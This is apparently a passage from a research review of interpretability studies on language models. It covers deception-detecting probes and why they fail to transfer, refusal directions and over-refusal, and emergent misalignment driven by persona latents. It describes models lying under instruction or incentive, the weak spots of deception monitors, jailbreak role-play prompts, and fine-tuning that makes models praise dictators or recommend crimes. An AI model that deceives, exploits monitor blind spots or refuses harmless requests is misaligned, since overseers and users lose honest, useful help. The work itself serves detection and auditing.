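The figure of 0.797 is too high as a forecast, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe using the same replies on which they report its score, which is why they call it a ceiling. Suppose that 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70. On a dataset with 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, the size of the smallest one here, each measured score has a standard error of about 0.07. If the errors are independent, the best of the 16 will score about 0.83 on average. With 100 replies of each kind, it will still score about 0.77. The real probes often give similar scores, which reduces this inflation but does not remove it.

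Choosing a probe after seeing the results also uses information that a monitor would not have. On the well-known facts, the general probe scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Someone who had seen the results could have reversed the probe and scored 0.626, closing most of the gap to 0.697. That dataset accounts for 30% of the total gain from type-specific probes.

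In one of two checks, the team chose the best probe on half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance, so some probes do work better on particular datasets. However, these ranks do not measure how much of the gain in AUROC would remain.

The other check is closer to what an auditor would do. For each type of deception, they generated new replies by instructing the model to deceive in that way or not to, using different wording from the training instructions, so the matching probe was fixed in advance. It ranked among the top three probes for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three types expected by chance, and beat the general probe for 12 of the 16. This is decent evidence that matching the probe to the type helps when the type is known, but weaker evidence about deception that nobody requested, because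 both the training and test data came from instructions.

The probes for the 16 types of deception also gave fewer than 16 distinct signals. They formed four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeit evidence. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores across the replies, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The groups do not follow the usual distinctions, since the probes for concealment and partial truth fell into the same group as the one for outright lies.

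An auditor who has labelled examples of the relevant deception can also train probes on them. When Natarajan and colleagues did this, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

High scores on one dataset often don't carry over to others. *Beyond Liars' Bench* measures this gap using four datasets from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies from open models. The team trained probes on standard examples plus 1,000 from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The table shows results for Mistral Small 3.1 at about two-thirds of the model's depth. The last two columns use activations from a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?" The researchers wrote the model's answer, "No", themselves.

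| What the model lies about | Trained elsewhere, read from the reply | Trained elsewhere, read from the follow-up | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

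The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the replies in each dataset, but probes trained on other data do not detect it. Using SAE latents did not improve transfer. In Gemma 2 27B, the transferred probe averaged 0.50 on ordinary activations and 0.48 on latents, while probes trained within each dataset averaged 0.77 on both.

The type of lie used in training affected the results, but no type was best everywhere. At the deeper of two layers, training on fabrications worked best for lies about being human, and training on omissions worked best for both kinds of lie about hazardous questions. For the gender secret, leaving out DolusChat was best. The order was different at the shallower layer, and a mixture of all three types was never best. The team did not test these differences for statistical significance, so some of the rankings may be noise.

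The scores near 0.13 are too far below 0.5 to be random errors. *Beyond Liars' Bench* suggests that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point to something simpler about this dataset, which is that the lies and the honest replies mostly use different words. In Llama 3.3 70B's replies, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies do. Flagging every denial, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of

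(125/139 + 1,865/2,000) / 2 ≈ 0.92

A probe that happened to associate denials with honesty would score far below 0.5 for the same reason.

Al Zami and colleagues compared replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer," which was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. They tested a direction built from the difference between the model's activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. This direction detected many other lies well, but on the identical sentences it scored 0.721, while random directions scored as high as 0.733.

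A more specific "knowledge direction" did better. To build it, the team put the same scripted denials after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then took the difference in means. It scored 0.793 on Llama's identical sentences and 0.840 on Mistral's, narrowly beat random directions on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials still followed different questions, so the direction may partly detect the topic. Even so, the result shows why the kind of deception matters, since the words of a false denial contain no evidence that it is a lie and the detector has to pick up what the model knows.

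A detector's accuracy also depends on whether the model was told to deceive. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that either instructed it to deceive or only gave it an incentive to do so (spontaneous deception). A probe trained on spontaneous cases classified 98% of instructed cases correctly, averaged over honest and deceptive replies. Probes trained on instructed cases reached at most 89% accuracy on spontaneous cases, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous cases.

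Telling types of deception apart was much harder. When Luikham trained a probe on instructed replies to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but more than 99% of honest replies. A probe trained on spontaneous replies identified 93% of the fabrications and 77% of the omissions. A monitor trained on instructed examples could therefore detect deception reasonably well and still be useless for identifying its type. The study covers one model, and a language model labelled the spontaneous deception.

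### A shared signal mixed with other signals

Poor transfer does not prove that different lies have nothing in common. Suppose that g is a direction shared by all lies, and s is a perpendicular direction for something that happens to accompany the training lies, such as disobeying an instruction. The training lies differ from honest replies by g + s, so a difference-in-means probe points along g + s. In a new setting, the instruction asks for a false answer, so the lies obey it and differ from honest replies by g − s. The probe then separates the two groups by

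(g + s) · (g − s) = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖²

If s is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe ranks honest replies above lies even though every lie contains g. Training on equal amounts of both kinds of data gives the probe direction (g + s) + (g − s) = 2g, which works in both settings.

Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern. They built a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements violate the user's expectation. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, but a probe trained on all their datasets did well on each one. This shows that a general direction exists, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find it without examples of each kind of lie, which the probe had seen in training.

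They also looked for narrower directions. After removing the general directions from the activations, they trained a new probe for each kind of truth, such as logical or ethical truth. Each probe still worked on its own kind but performed near chance on the others. Llama 3.3 70B therefore has both general and specific directions, so narrower divisions may still be useful even when a general probe works.

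Comparing probes by the angle between them can hide what they share. Ying and colleagues used a version of cosine similarity that takes account of Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

cosΣ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the scores that probes a and b give to the same texts. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. Probes pointing along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, so they would flag nearly the same texts. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But calculating it requires a probe trained on the test dataset, so it cannot predict performance on a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples.

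Von Klinski and colleagues tested directly for misleading signals like s. They collected 8,916 replies in which three models answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They then placed both answers after the same character description, so that a probe could not separate the answers using the description. Another test reversed the usual link between telling the truth and following instructions. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

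| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

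The team designed the last probe to avoid this problem by adding questions where obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore expected, but its improvement on the character test is a real gain. That gain supports one broad detector for false statements, provided that the training data separate falsehood from the features that usually accompany it. Other misleading signals probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 on the character test.

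These results may explain one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples. The model was instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, but it truthfully answered a question about software problems. The general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, possibly because it detected that the model had breached its role by being honest. The probe for outright lies classified the answer correctly.

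Training a probe on several datasets sometimes improves its performance on datasets it wasn't trained on. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth averaged 0.850. Training on the DolusChat mixture in *Beyond Liars' Bench* brought no such benefit, perhaps because its three types of lie came from a single source and shared the same misleading signals.

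### Transfer across models, formats and languages

Nyoma (2026) argues in *Rift* that the signal of deception is partly universal. Because models have different activation spaces, Nyoma gave each model the same 48 neutral prompts and described any other activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for those prompts. Each activation thus becomes 48 numbers that can be compared across models. A probe trained on one of three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B) detected lies in the other two with a mean AUROC of 0.933. When Nyoma also changed how the model came to lie, from a role-play instruction to a bluffing game, the mean was 0.821. Within Qwen, a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

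Prompt length could explain some of this, because the prompts for lies were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to make the lengths equal. Transfer between languages stayed at 1.000, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. The filler affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so the cause of that drop is unclear.

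These findings hardly conflict with Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion, though they sound like its opposite. In Nyoma's experiments, every lie is a false answer to a simple factual question, and the prompt always told the model to lie or to mislead the user. The experiments vary the model, the language and the subject, but not the type of deception. The two studies agree where they overlap. Natarajan and colleagues also found that the subject made little difference, and their general probe scored 0.984 on a game much like Nyoma's bluffing game.

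Nyoma's results do not show whether the signal extends to omissions, exaggerations or denials of knowledge. Every lie came with a request to deceive, and no honest answer did, so a probe could transfer between languages by detecting the request instead of the lie. The drop from 0.933 to 0.821 when the format changed suggests that part of the signal comes from the format.

### Detecting a lie and preventing one

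A direction that detects lies may not control them. When Nyoma added the lie direction to Qwen during honest answers, Qwen produced no plausible lies in eight attempts. It produced nonsense instead, such as "Harmony" in place of Mercury. A looser criterion had counted all eight attempts as successes because the correct word had disappeared from the answers. Subtracting the direction when Qwen was lying never restored the truth.

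A probe can detect either a cause or a consequence of lying, and changing a consequence does not change whether the model lies. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, steering along specific truth directions made Llama more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. A broad unit may therefore be suitable for monitoring, and narrower units for intervention.

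Luikham found that the best token position for detecting deception also differs from the best one for deriving a steering direction. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604), but directions taken from that token steered the model best. Subtracting the direction derived from examples of instructed deception lowered the average omission score in spontaneous scenarios from 50 to 17 on a 100-point scale, and adding it raised the fabrication score from 6 to 85. Directions derived from spontaneous deception usually had weaker effects in instructed scenarios, so instructed examples were generally better for steering, although spontaneous ones were better for training probes.

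This helps interpret the September 2025 finding by DeLeeuw and colleagues that adjusting more than 100 latents with labels related to deception did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a game. That failure has at least three possible explanations.

The labels may be wrong, for example because the latents respond to stories about liars. In Gemma, most latents with such labels were inactive when the model lied, and turning down a latent that is already at zero has no effect. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the steering tests used a different model.

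The dictionary may also divide deception at the wrong granularity. If the decision to lie depends on many latents together, adjusting them one at a time will leave most of it intact. Absorption could have left a general deception latent that fails to fire on some cases of deception.

Alternatively, the intervention may have been too weak. The team's tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas by turning down latents for bananas, but a decision may be harder to change than a topic, especially when the prompt tells the model that winning is its only concern. Luikham reduced deception in Llama 3.1 70B, a closely related model, by adding directions at 14 layers and at every token, so some forms of steering can reduce lying in such models.

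Decomposing an effective steering direction into a sum of the dictionary's latents would help to decide between these explanations. If a few latents with unrelated labels made up most of the direction, that would suggest bad labelling. If many latents each contributed a little, that would suggest the wrong granularity. If the latents labelled "deception" made up most of the direction, the original intervention was probably too weak.

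### Deception latents in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic's 2026 audits combined several latents and several methods. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE latents, activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) and attribution graphs, which trace how internal units influence each other and the output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. According to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of that card, an automated system selected latents for concepts including deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores the model) and awareness of being tested, then used them to monitor samples of the model's transcripts during training.

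The latents were fairly narrow. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", among others. Anthropic also used gradients to estimate which latents influenced the model's output. This method can find latents that a keyword search would miss, such as the one for guilt.

A set of narrow latents suits an investigator, who can read the transcript and discard a misleading clue, but an automatic alarm has to meet a stricter standard. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, and none of their six detectors caught half of the lies on any of four models. Adding detectors together did not always help. On Llama, the direction built from deceptive and honest characters caught 47% of lies at this threshold, and adding the knowledge direction to it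 lowered that to 38%.

The evidence favours a few detectors over either one or sixteen. A broad detector can cover false statements if its training examples include both lies the model was instructed to tell and lies that violate its instructions. Denials of knowledge need their own detector, because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive. Omissions need at least their own test set, because they contain no false statements to detect. An auditor should choose the detectors using one set of labelled replies and test them on another, preferably one in which nobody told the model to deceive.

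## Refusal: many directions with one effect

Refusal once looked simpler than deception. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed one difference-in-means direction for each of several chat models, reported that adding it made a model refuse harmless instructions, and concluded that a single direction governs refusal. That work dealt with unsafe requests, but a chatbot may also decline because it cannot open an audio file or because the user has left out a detail it needs. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals by their reasons and lists 16 kinds.

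### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction covers this wider range. They took 11 kinds of refusal from four public test sets. Six kinds involve safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two involve requests that need abilities the model lacks, including "humanizing" requests that treat it as a person. Two involve requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer. They call the last kind over-refusal, meaning refusal of a harmless request, but they find its direction by comparing unsafe prompts with benign ones that only sound unsafe.

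For each kind, the team averaged a model's activations just before its reply to 32 prompts that it rightly refused, then subtracted the same average for 32 benign prompts that it answered. They did this for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat.

In Gemma, the cosine between two kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the full range was −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling error does not explain the differences, because directions built from different prompts of the same kind had an average cosine of at least 0.97. A clustering algorithm put the safety directions in one group, along with "over-refusal", and the four directions for missing information or ability in another. Averaging the published cosines gives:

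| Pair of directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Both from the safety group | 0.71 |
| Both from the information and ability group | 0.64 |
| One from each group | 0.42 |

All four directions in the second group come from one test set, CoCoNot, so the groups could partly reflect the source of the prompts. CoCoNot also includes unsafe requests, and the direction for those requests has an average cosine of 0.77 with the other safety directions and 0.64 with the four directions in the second group. The grouping therefore follows the kind of refusal. But the other safety directions have an average cosine of only 0.38 with those four, so the source of the prompts also matters.

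A cosine near 0.5 is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because ten of the 11 directions use benign prompts from the same pool. Suppose that the averages for two kinds of refusal are m + u₁ and m + u₂, and the benign average is m + w, where u₁, u₂ and w are perpendicular and equally long. The two refusal directions are then u₁ − w and u₂ − w, and their cosine is

‖w‖² / (√2‖w‖ × √2‖w‖) = 1/2

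The two kinds of refusal here share only the prompts they are compared with. Directions can also look similar by chance, because activations vary along few dimensions at the point where a model is about to reply. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, estimated that unrelated directions at that point can reach cosines of 0.41 to 0.51 in three other models.

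Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, provide better evidence that refusals share something. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on matching topics. In each set, one prompt asks about something that does not exist, another asks for something unsafe, and the other two are answerable near-copies of these. The knowledge and safety directions each subtract a different control, so they do not share a benign average. Across six models, the cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79.

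The two kinds of refusal overlap but are not interchangeable. At the same layers, a probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that earlier layers determine whether a model refuses and later layers specify the grounds.

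### One effect, several styles

Joad and colleagues next added each direction to the models' activations. They used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. In a separate test, a language model classified the reasons given in 25 steered replies per direction. The table shows some results for Gemma.

| Direction added | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Most common reason given |
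|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing requests | 100% | 97% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Unsupported requests | 98% | 97% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | Request unclear (76%) |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | Harm or ethics (72%) |
| Unqualified advice | 100% | 100% | Harm or ethics (100%) |

Every direction made the model refuse almost everything, but the replies differed. When the user asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for incomplete requests made the model reply that it did not understand the question. The humanizing direction made it reply that an AI assistant is not capable of stealing.

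The pattern is less clear in the other models. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had no real effect, leaving refusals at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for benign ones. The humanizing direction most often led to refusals on safety grounds in both Llama and Qwen.

Measuring at full strength also exaggerates how similar the directions are, because the model then refuses nearly every prompt. At 60% of that strength, Gemma refused at least 94% of harmful prompts with each of the 11 directions. But it also refused 96% to 100% of benign prompts with the safety directions, compared with 47% to 71% with the other four. Part of this gap may simply be because the safety directions cause refusal at lower strengths.

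### How different directions can have the same effect

Different directions can have the same effect because whether a model refuses is a single outcome, while a direction has thousands of components. Suppose that the model refuses when the score w · x passes a threshold, where x is the activation and w is a fixed vector. Adding a direction r with strength α changes the score by

α(w · r)

Because w · r is a single number, all directions with the same value have the same effect on refusal, whatever else they change. Two directions can have the same value because they share a component. For example, the directions could be g + s₁ and g + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are perpendicular to g and to each other. If w points along g, then g makes the model refuse, and s₁ and s₂ can change the style. If g, s₁ and s₂ are equally long, the two directions have a cosine of 0.5.

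But two directions can have the same effect even if they are perpendicular. If w = u + v, where u and v are perpendicular and equally long, moving the same distance along either u or v raises the score along w by the same amount. In Gemma, the directions for incomplete requests and "over-refusal" are nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.06), yet each led the model to refuse more than 90% of the test prompts.

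Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding a component that the later layers discard to a steering direction also leaves the output unchanged. In their tests on five traits, which included politeness and truthfulness but not refusal, adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference to the trait scores.

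Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar result for refusals due to lack of knowledge. Kazei obtained one direction for Qwen3-1.7B from a probe, one from a single SAE latent and one by direct optimization. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but on questions the model had previously answered wrongly, each could make it begin most replies with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff".

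Only about a third of those replies were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. With the probe's direction at one strength, 97% of 30 replies opened like refusals, but only 30% were refusals when judged as a whole. The apparent effect therefore depends on whether the first word or the full reply is scored, even though both are yes-or-no measures.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that refusal spans several dimensions, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

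### A shared core and specific latents

Joad and colleagues used SAEs to look for what the directions have in common. For each kind of refusal, they scored every latent by how much more often it was active before refusals than before ordinary answers:

score = (share of rightly refused prompts on which it is active) − (share of answered benign prompts on which it is active)

A latent that is active on 90% of the refused prompts and 20% of the answered ones scores 0.70. The score does not depend on how strongly the latent is active. The team averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring latents for each kind and steered Gemma and Llama with the average. Refusal and over-refusal again rose together in Gemma and, for most kinds, in Llama. Random latents had much weaker effects.

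They then listed the 1,000 highest-scoring latents for each kind, out of 16,384, at three layers of Gemma. They report that 878 to 893 latents appear in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. The true number must be smaller, because any latent in all 11 lists is shared by every pair of lists, and their pairwise counts show two of the lists sharing only 787, 767 and 731 latents at the three layers. Even these overlaps are far larger than chance, since two random lists would share about 61 latents.

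However, the size of the core is less certain than its existence. Only a few latents in a sparse dictionary are active at any one token, so many of the 1,000 probably have scores close to zero and little to do with refusal.

Combining the same latents in different proportions can produce quite different directions. For example, if two latents have perpendicular directions a and b of equal length, then 3a + b and a + 3b have a cosine similarity of only 0.6. Distinct refusal directions can therefore share a large core of latents.

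Some latents outside the core are specific to one or a few kinds of refusal. For example, unsupported requests have latents for drawing pictures and transcribing audio, and humanizing requests have latents for exact predictions about the future. These labels describe what the user asked for, so the latents may detect the request rather than shape the refusal. Labels for shared latents can also mislead. A language model labelled one latent as requests with missing input when shown examples from all the test sets, but as malware and doxxing when shown only examples about crime.

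To separate the kind of refusal from the topic, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but change the appropriate reason for refusing. They built directions from the rewritten prompts and steered Gemma with them. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The five other rewrites changed the count for the intended reason by at most 7, and two of them lowered it slightly. The directions carry some information about the reason for refusing, but most of the evidence comes from one of the six tests.

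Kazei's experiment shows why it helps to test latents individually. The refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B overlapped with latents for hedging, official language, politeness, apology and the opening word "As". The apology latent was active on 97% of refusals, but steering with it never produced an apologetic opening. Steering with the "As" latent changed the next word to a refusal opening in all 30 cases tested. That latent was also active on 49% of wrong answers, so a monitor that only checked whether it was active would raise many false alarms.

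A common core with specific additions resembles the description of personality disorder by general severity and specific traits, though the comparison is an inference.

### Which count to use

The number of units depends on what one counts. For Gemma 2 9B, Joad and colleagues' results support four different answers.

| Unit | Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on whether the model refuses, at high strength | 1 | Will this push make the model refuse more? |
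| Groups of similar directions | 2 | Does the model represent safety refusals differently from others? |
| Most common reasons in steered replies | 3 | What will the user be told? |
| Distinct directions | 11 | Could a detector tell this kind of refusal from the others? |

The researchers chose to test 11 directions, so that number doesn't show how many kinds of refusal there are. The directions seem to have a single effect partly because the outcome was measured as yes or no, which can't capture a change of style. But this measure could still have shown some directions increasing refusals of harmful prompts without affecting benign ones, and no direction did this at high strength.

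A refusal rate also doesn't show whether the model's stated reason is appropriate. After an update, a chatbot could have the same refusal rate but give a warning about harmful content when users forget to attach a document, instead of asking for the document. If a model turns down a harmful request by falsely claiming that it can't help, the refusal may be right, but the false explanation matters to an auditor looking for deception.

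Mistaken refusals may need separate treatment as well. Joad and colleagues built a direction from benign prompts that the model had wrongly refused, and its average cosine with the main refusal direction was only about 0.10. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports a higher cosine, 0.41, in Llama 3.1 8B. It also reports that refusals of harmful requests shared a direction across tasks, while the directions for mistaken refusals differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. An auditor should therefore measure mistaken refusals separately for each task, and should not assume that those caused by steering resemble those in ordinary use.

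More detailed labels are not necessarily less reliable. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) coded replies to harmful requests by whether the model complied, what reason it gave for refusing and how it worded the refusal. On 100 replies, two coders agreed perfectly about compliance and reasons (kappa of 1.0) and almost perfectly about wording (0.95 on average). Both coders had helped develop the scheme, so outsiders might agree less.

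In Joad and colleagues' check of the simpler yes-or-no label, pairs of annotators agreed with kappas of 0.79 to 0.91. The replies being labeled included more borderline cases, such as asking what food the user's friend likes in response to a request for a restaurant recommendation. With a yes-or-no label, annotators must call that either a refusal or an answer. A separate code for requests for clarification would avoid this forced choice.

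## Broad misalignment: one trait behind many behaviours

Training a model on one narrow fault can make it behave badly in many unrelated settings, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

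This is the best case so far for treating a safety concept as one broad unit, because training changed behaviours that were absent from the training examples. But the size of the effect depends on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

### What changed inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Every bad dataset made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching good datasets did not. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

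They then compared the models before and after fine-tuning, using one SAE with 2.1 million latents. They ran each model on 44 prompts, averaged each latent's activity, and kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, then adjusted the strength for the 40 that produced the most misalignment so that at most 10% of replies were incoherent. This left ten latents. Unlike in a keyword search, they selected latents by what the latents did and read the labels afterwards.

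The strongest of the ten, which the team calls the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), especially ones telling the model to play a character without limits. It distinguished these role-play prompts from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Raising its activation made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and lowering it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

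Raising the latent in the original model also reduced the training loss on every bad-advice dataset and increased it on almost all the good-advice datasets. This suggests why training on narrow bad advice affects other behaviours. Strengthening one existing latent helps the model fit thousands of bad answers at once, but it also changes the other behaviours linked to that latent.

The increase in this latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. That result was partly to be expected, because the team had ranked the latents using nine of the same misaligned models. Models outside that group provide a better test. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the latent's activity rose even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

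Even in this study, the broad trait had parts. Of the other nine latents, six relate to sarcasm, understatement or scathing reviews, and three to fiction or first-person narrative. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a satire latent did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice activated the sarcasm latents more, and those trained on subtly bad advice activated the understatement latent.

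### Similar directions in differently trained models

Wang and colleagues summarize work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found a misalignment direction without a dictionary. They took a misaligned model's mean activations on misaligned replies and subtracted its mean activations on aligned replies. Adding this direction made an ordinary model misaligned, and removing it from models with different bad training made them more aligned. The same method also produced directions for specific kinds of misalignment.

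In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether such models also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed activations along that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. Three random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average (368 × (5/368)³).

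They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output. Misaligned replies fell from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, but it is better evidence than the shared ranking. All three directions came from the same pairs of replies, which the medical copy had written, so the rankings were likely to be somewhat similar anyway.

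In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's dictionary comparison on four open models. They selected 126 latents by label and increase in activity, and 25 of these produced misalignment when steered. Steering one latent for jailbreak characters in Gemma 3 27B led to 62% misaligned replies, compared with at most 35% from the fine-tuned models.

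Their results also show differences within the trait. On the same prompt, the three strongest latents in Gemma 2 9B produced fantasies of being worshipped, strict rules about gender roles and calls for mass mobilization. Turning down the strongest latents in Gemma 2 and Qwen also did not consistently realign misaligned models, so a latent that can produce misalignment is not always the one that produces it in a fine-tuned model.

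Other attempts at replication have been less successful. Nadaf cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which the effect was largely absent across open models. In Nadaf's own training runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of replies were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original finding. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small properties of the training data matter a great deal. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but differences in reply length explained much of the apparent recovery.

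### Persona vectors for chosen traits

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic started instead by naming a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that the method prompts a model both to show the trait and to suppress it. A second model discards replies that are incoherent or don't follow the prompt, and the persona vector is the difference in means between the two sets of remaining replies. Chen and colleagues built vectors for sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination (inventing facts). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), steering along such vectors can induce or suppress misalignment.

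A persona vector is as broad or narrow as the description used to build it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of eliciting a trait all gave directions that worked for steering, but these directions brought out different facets of the trait.

They also traced vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Useful vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished model. This fits OpenAI's explanation that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model has already learned. But evil was near full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Later, training the model on example conversations weakened only the impolite trait, and then training it to prefer some replies over others weakened evil and sycophancy. These differences are a reason to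 keep the traits separate.

### How far the bad behaviours move together

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) directly tested how broad the effect is. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours in the resulting 104 models. One shared component explained 77.5% of the variance in how much the behaviours changed. The second component, mostly deception, explained 9.8%, and the third, mostly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explained 4.1%.

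If pᵢ is the share of variance explained by component i, the effective number of dimensions is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²)

This would be 8 if all the behaviours varied independently and equally, and 1 if they always moved together. The result was 1.63, which seems to be evidence for one broad trait. That trait resembles the general factor that some psychiatrists find behind many symptoms, though the comparison is an inference.

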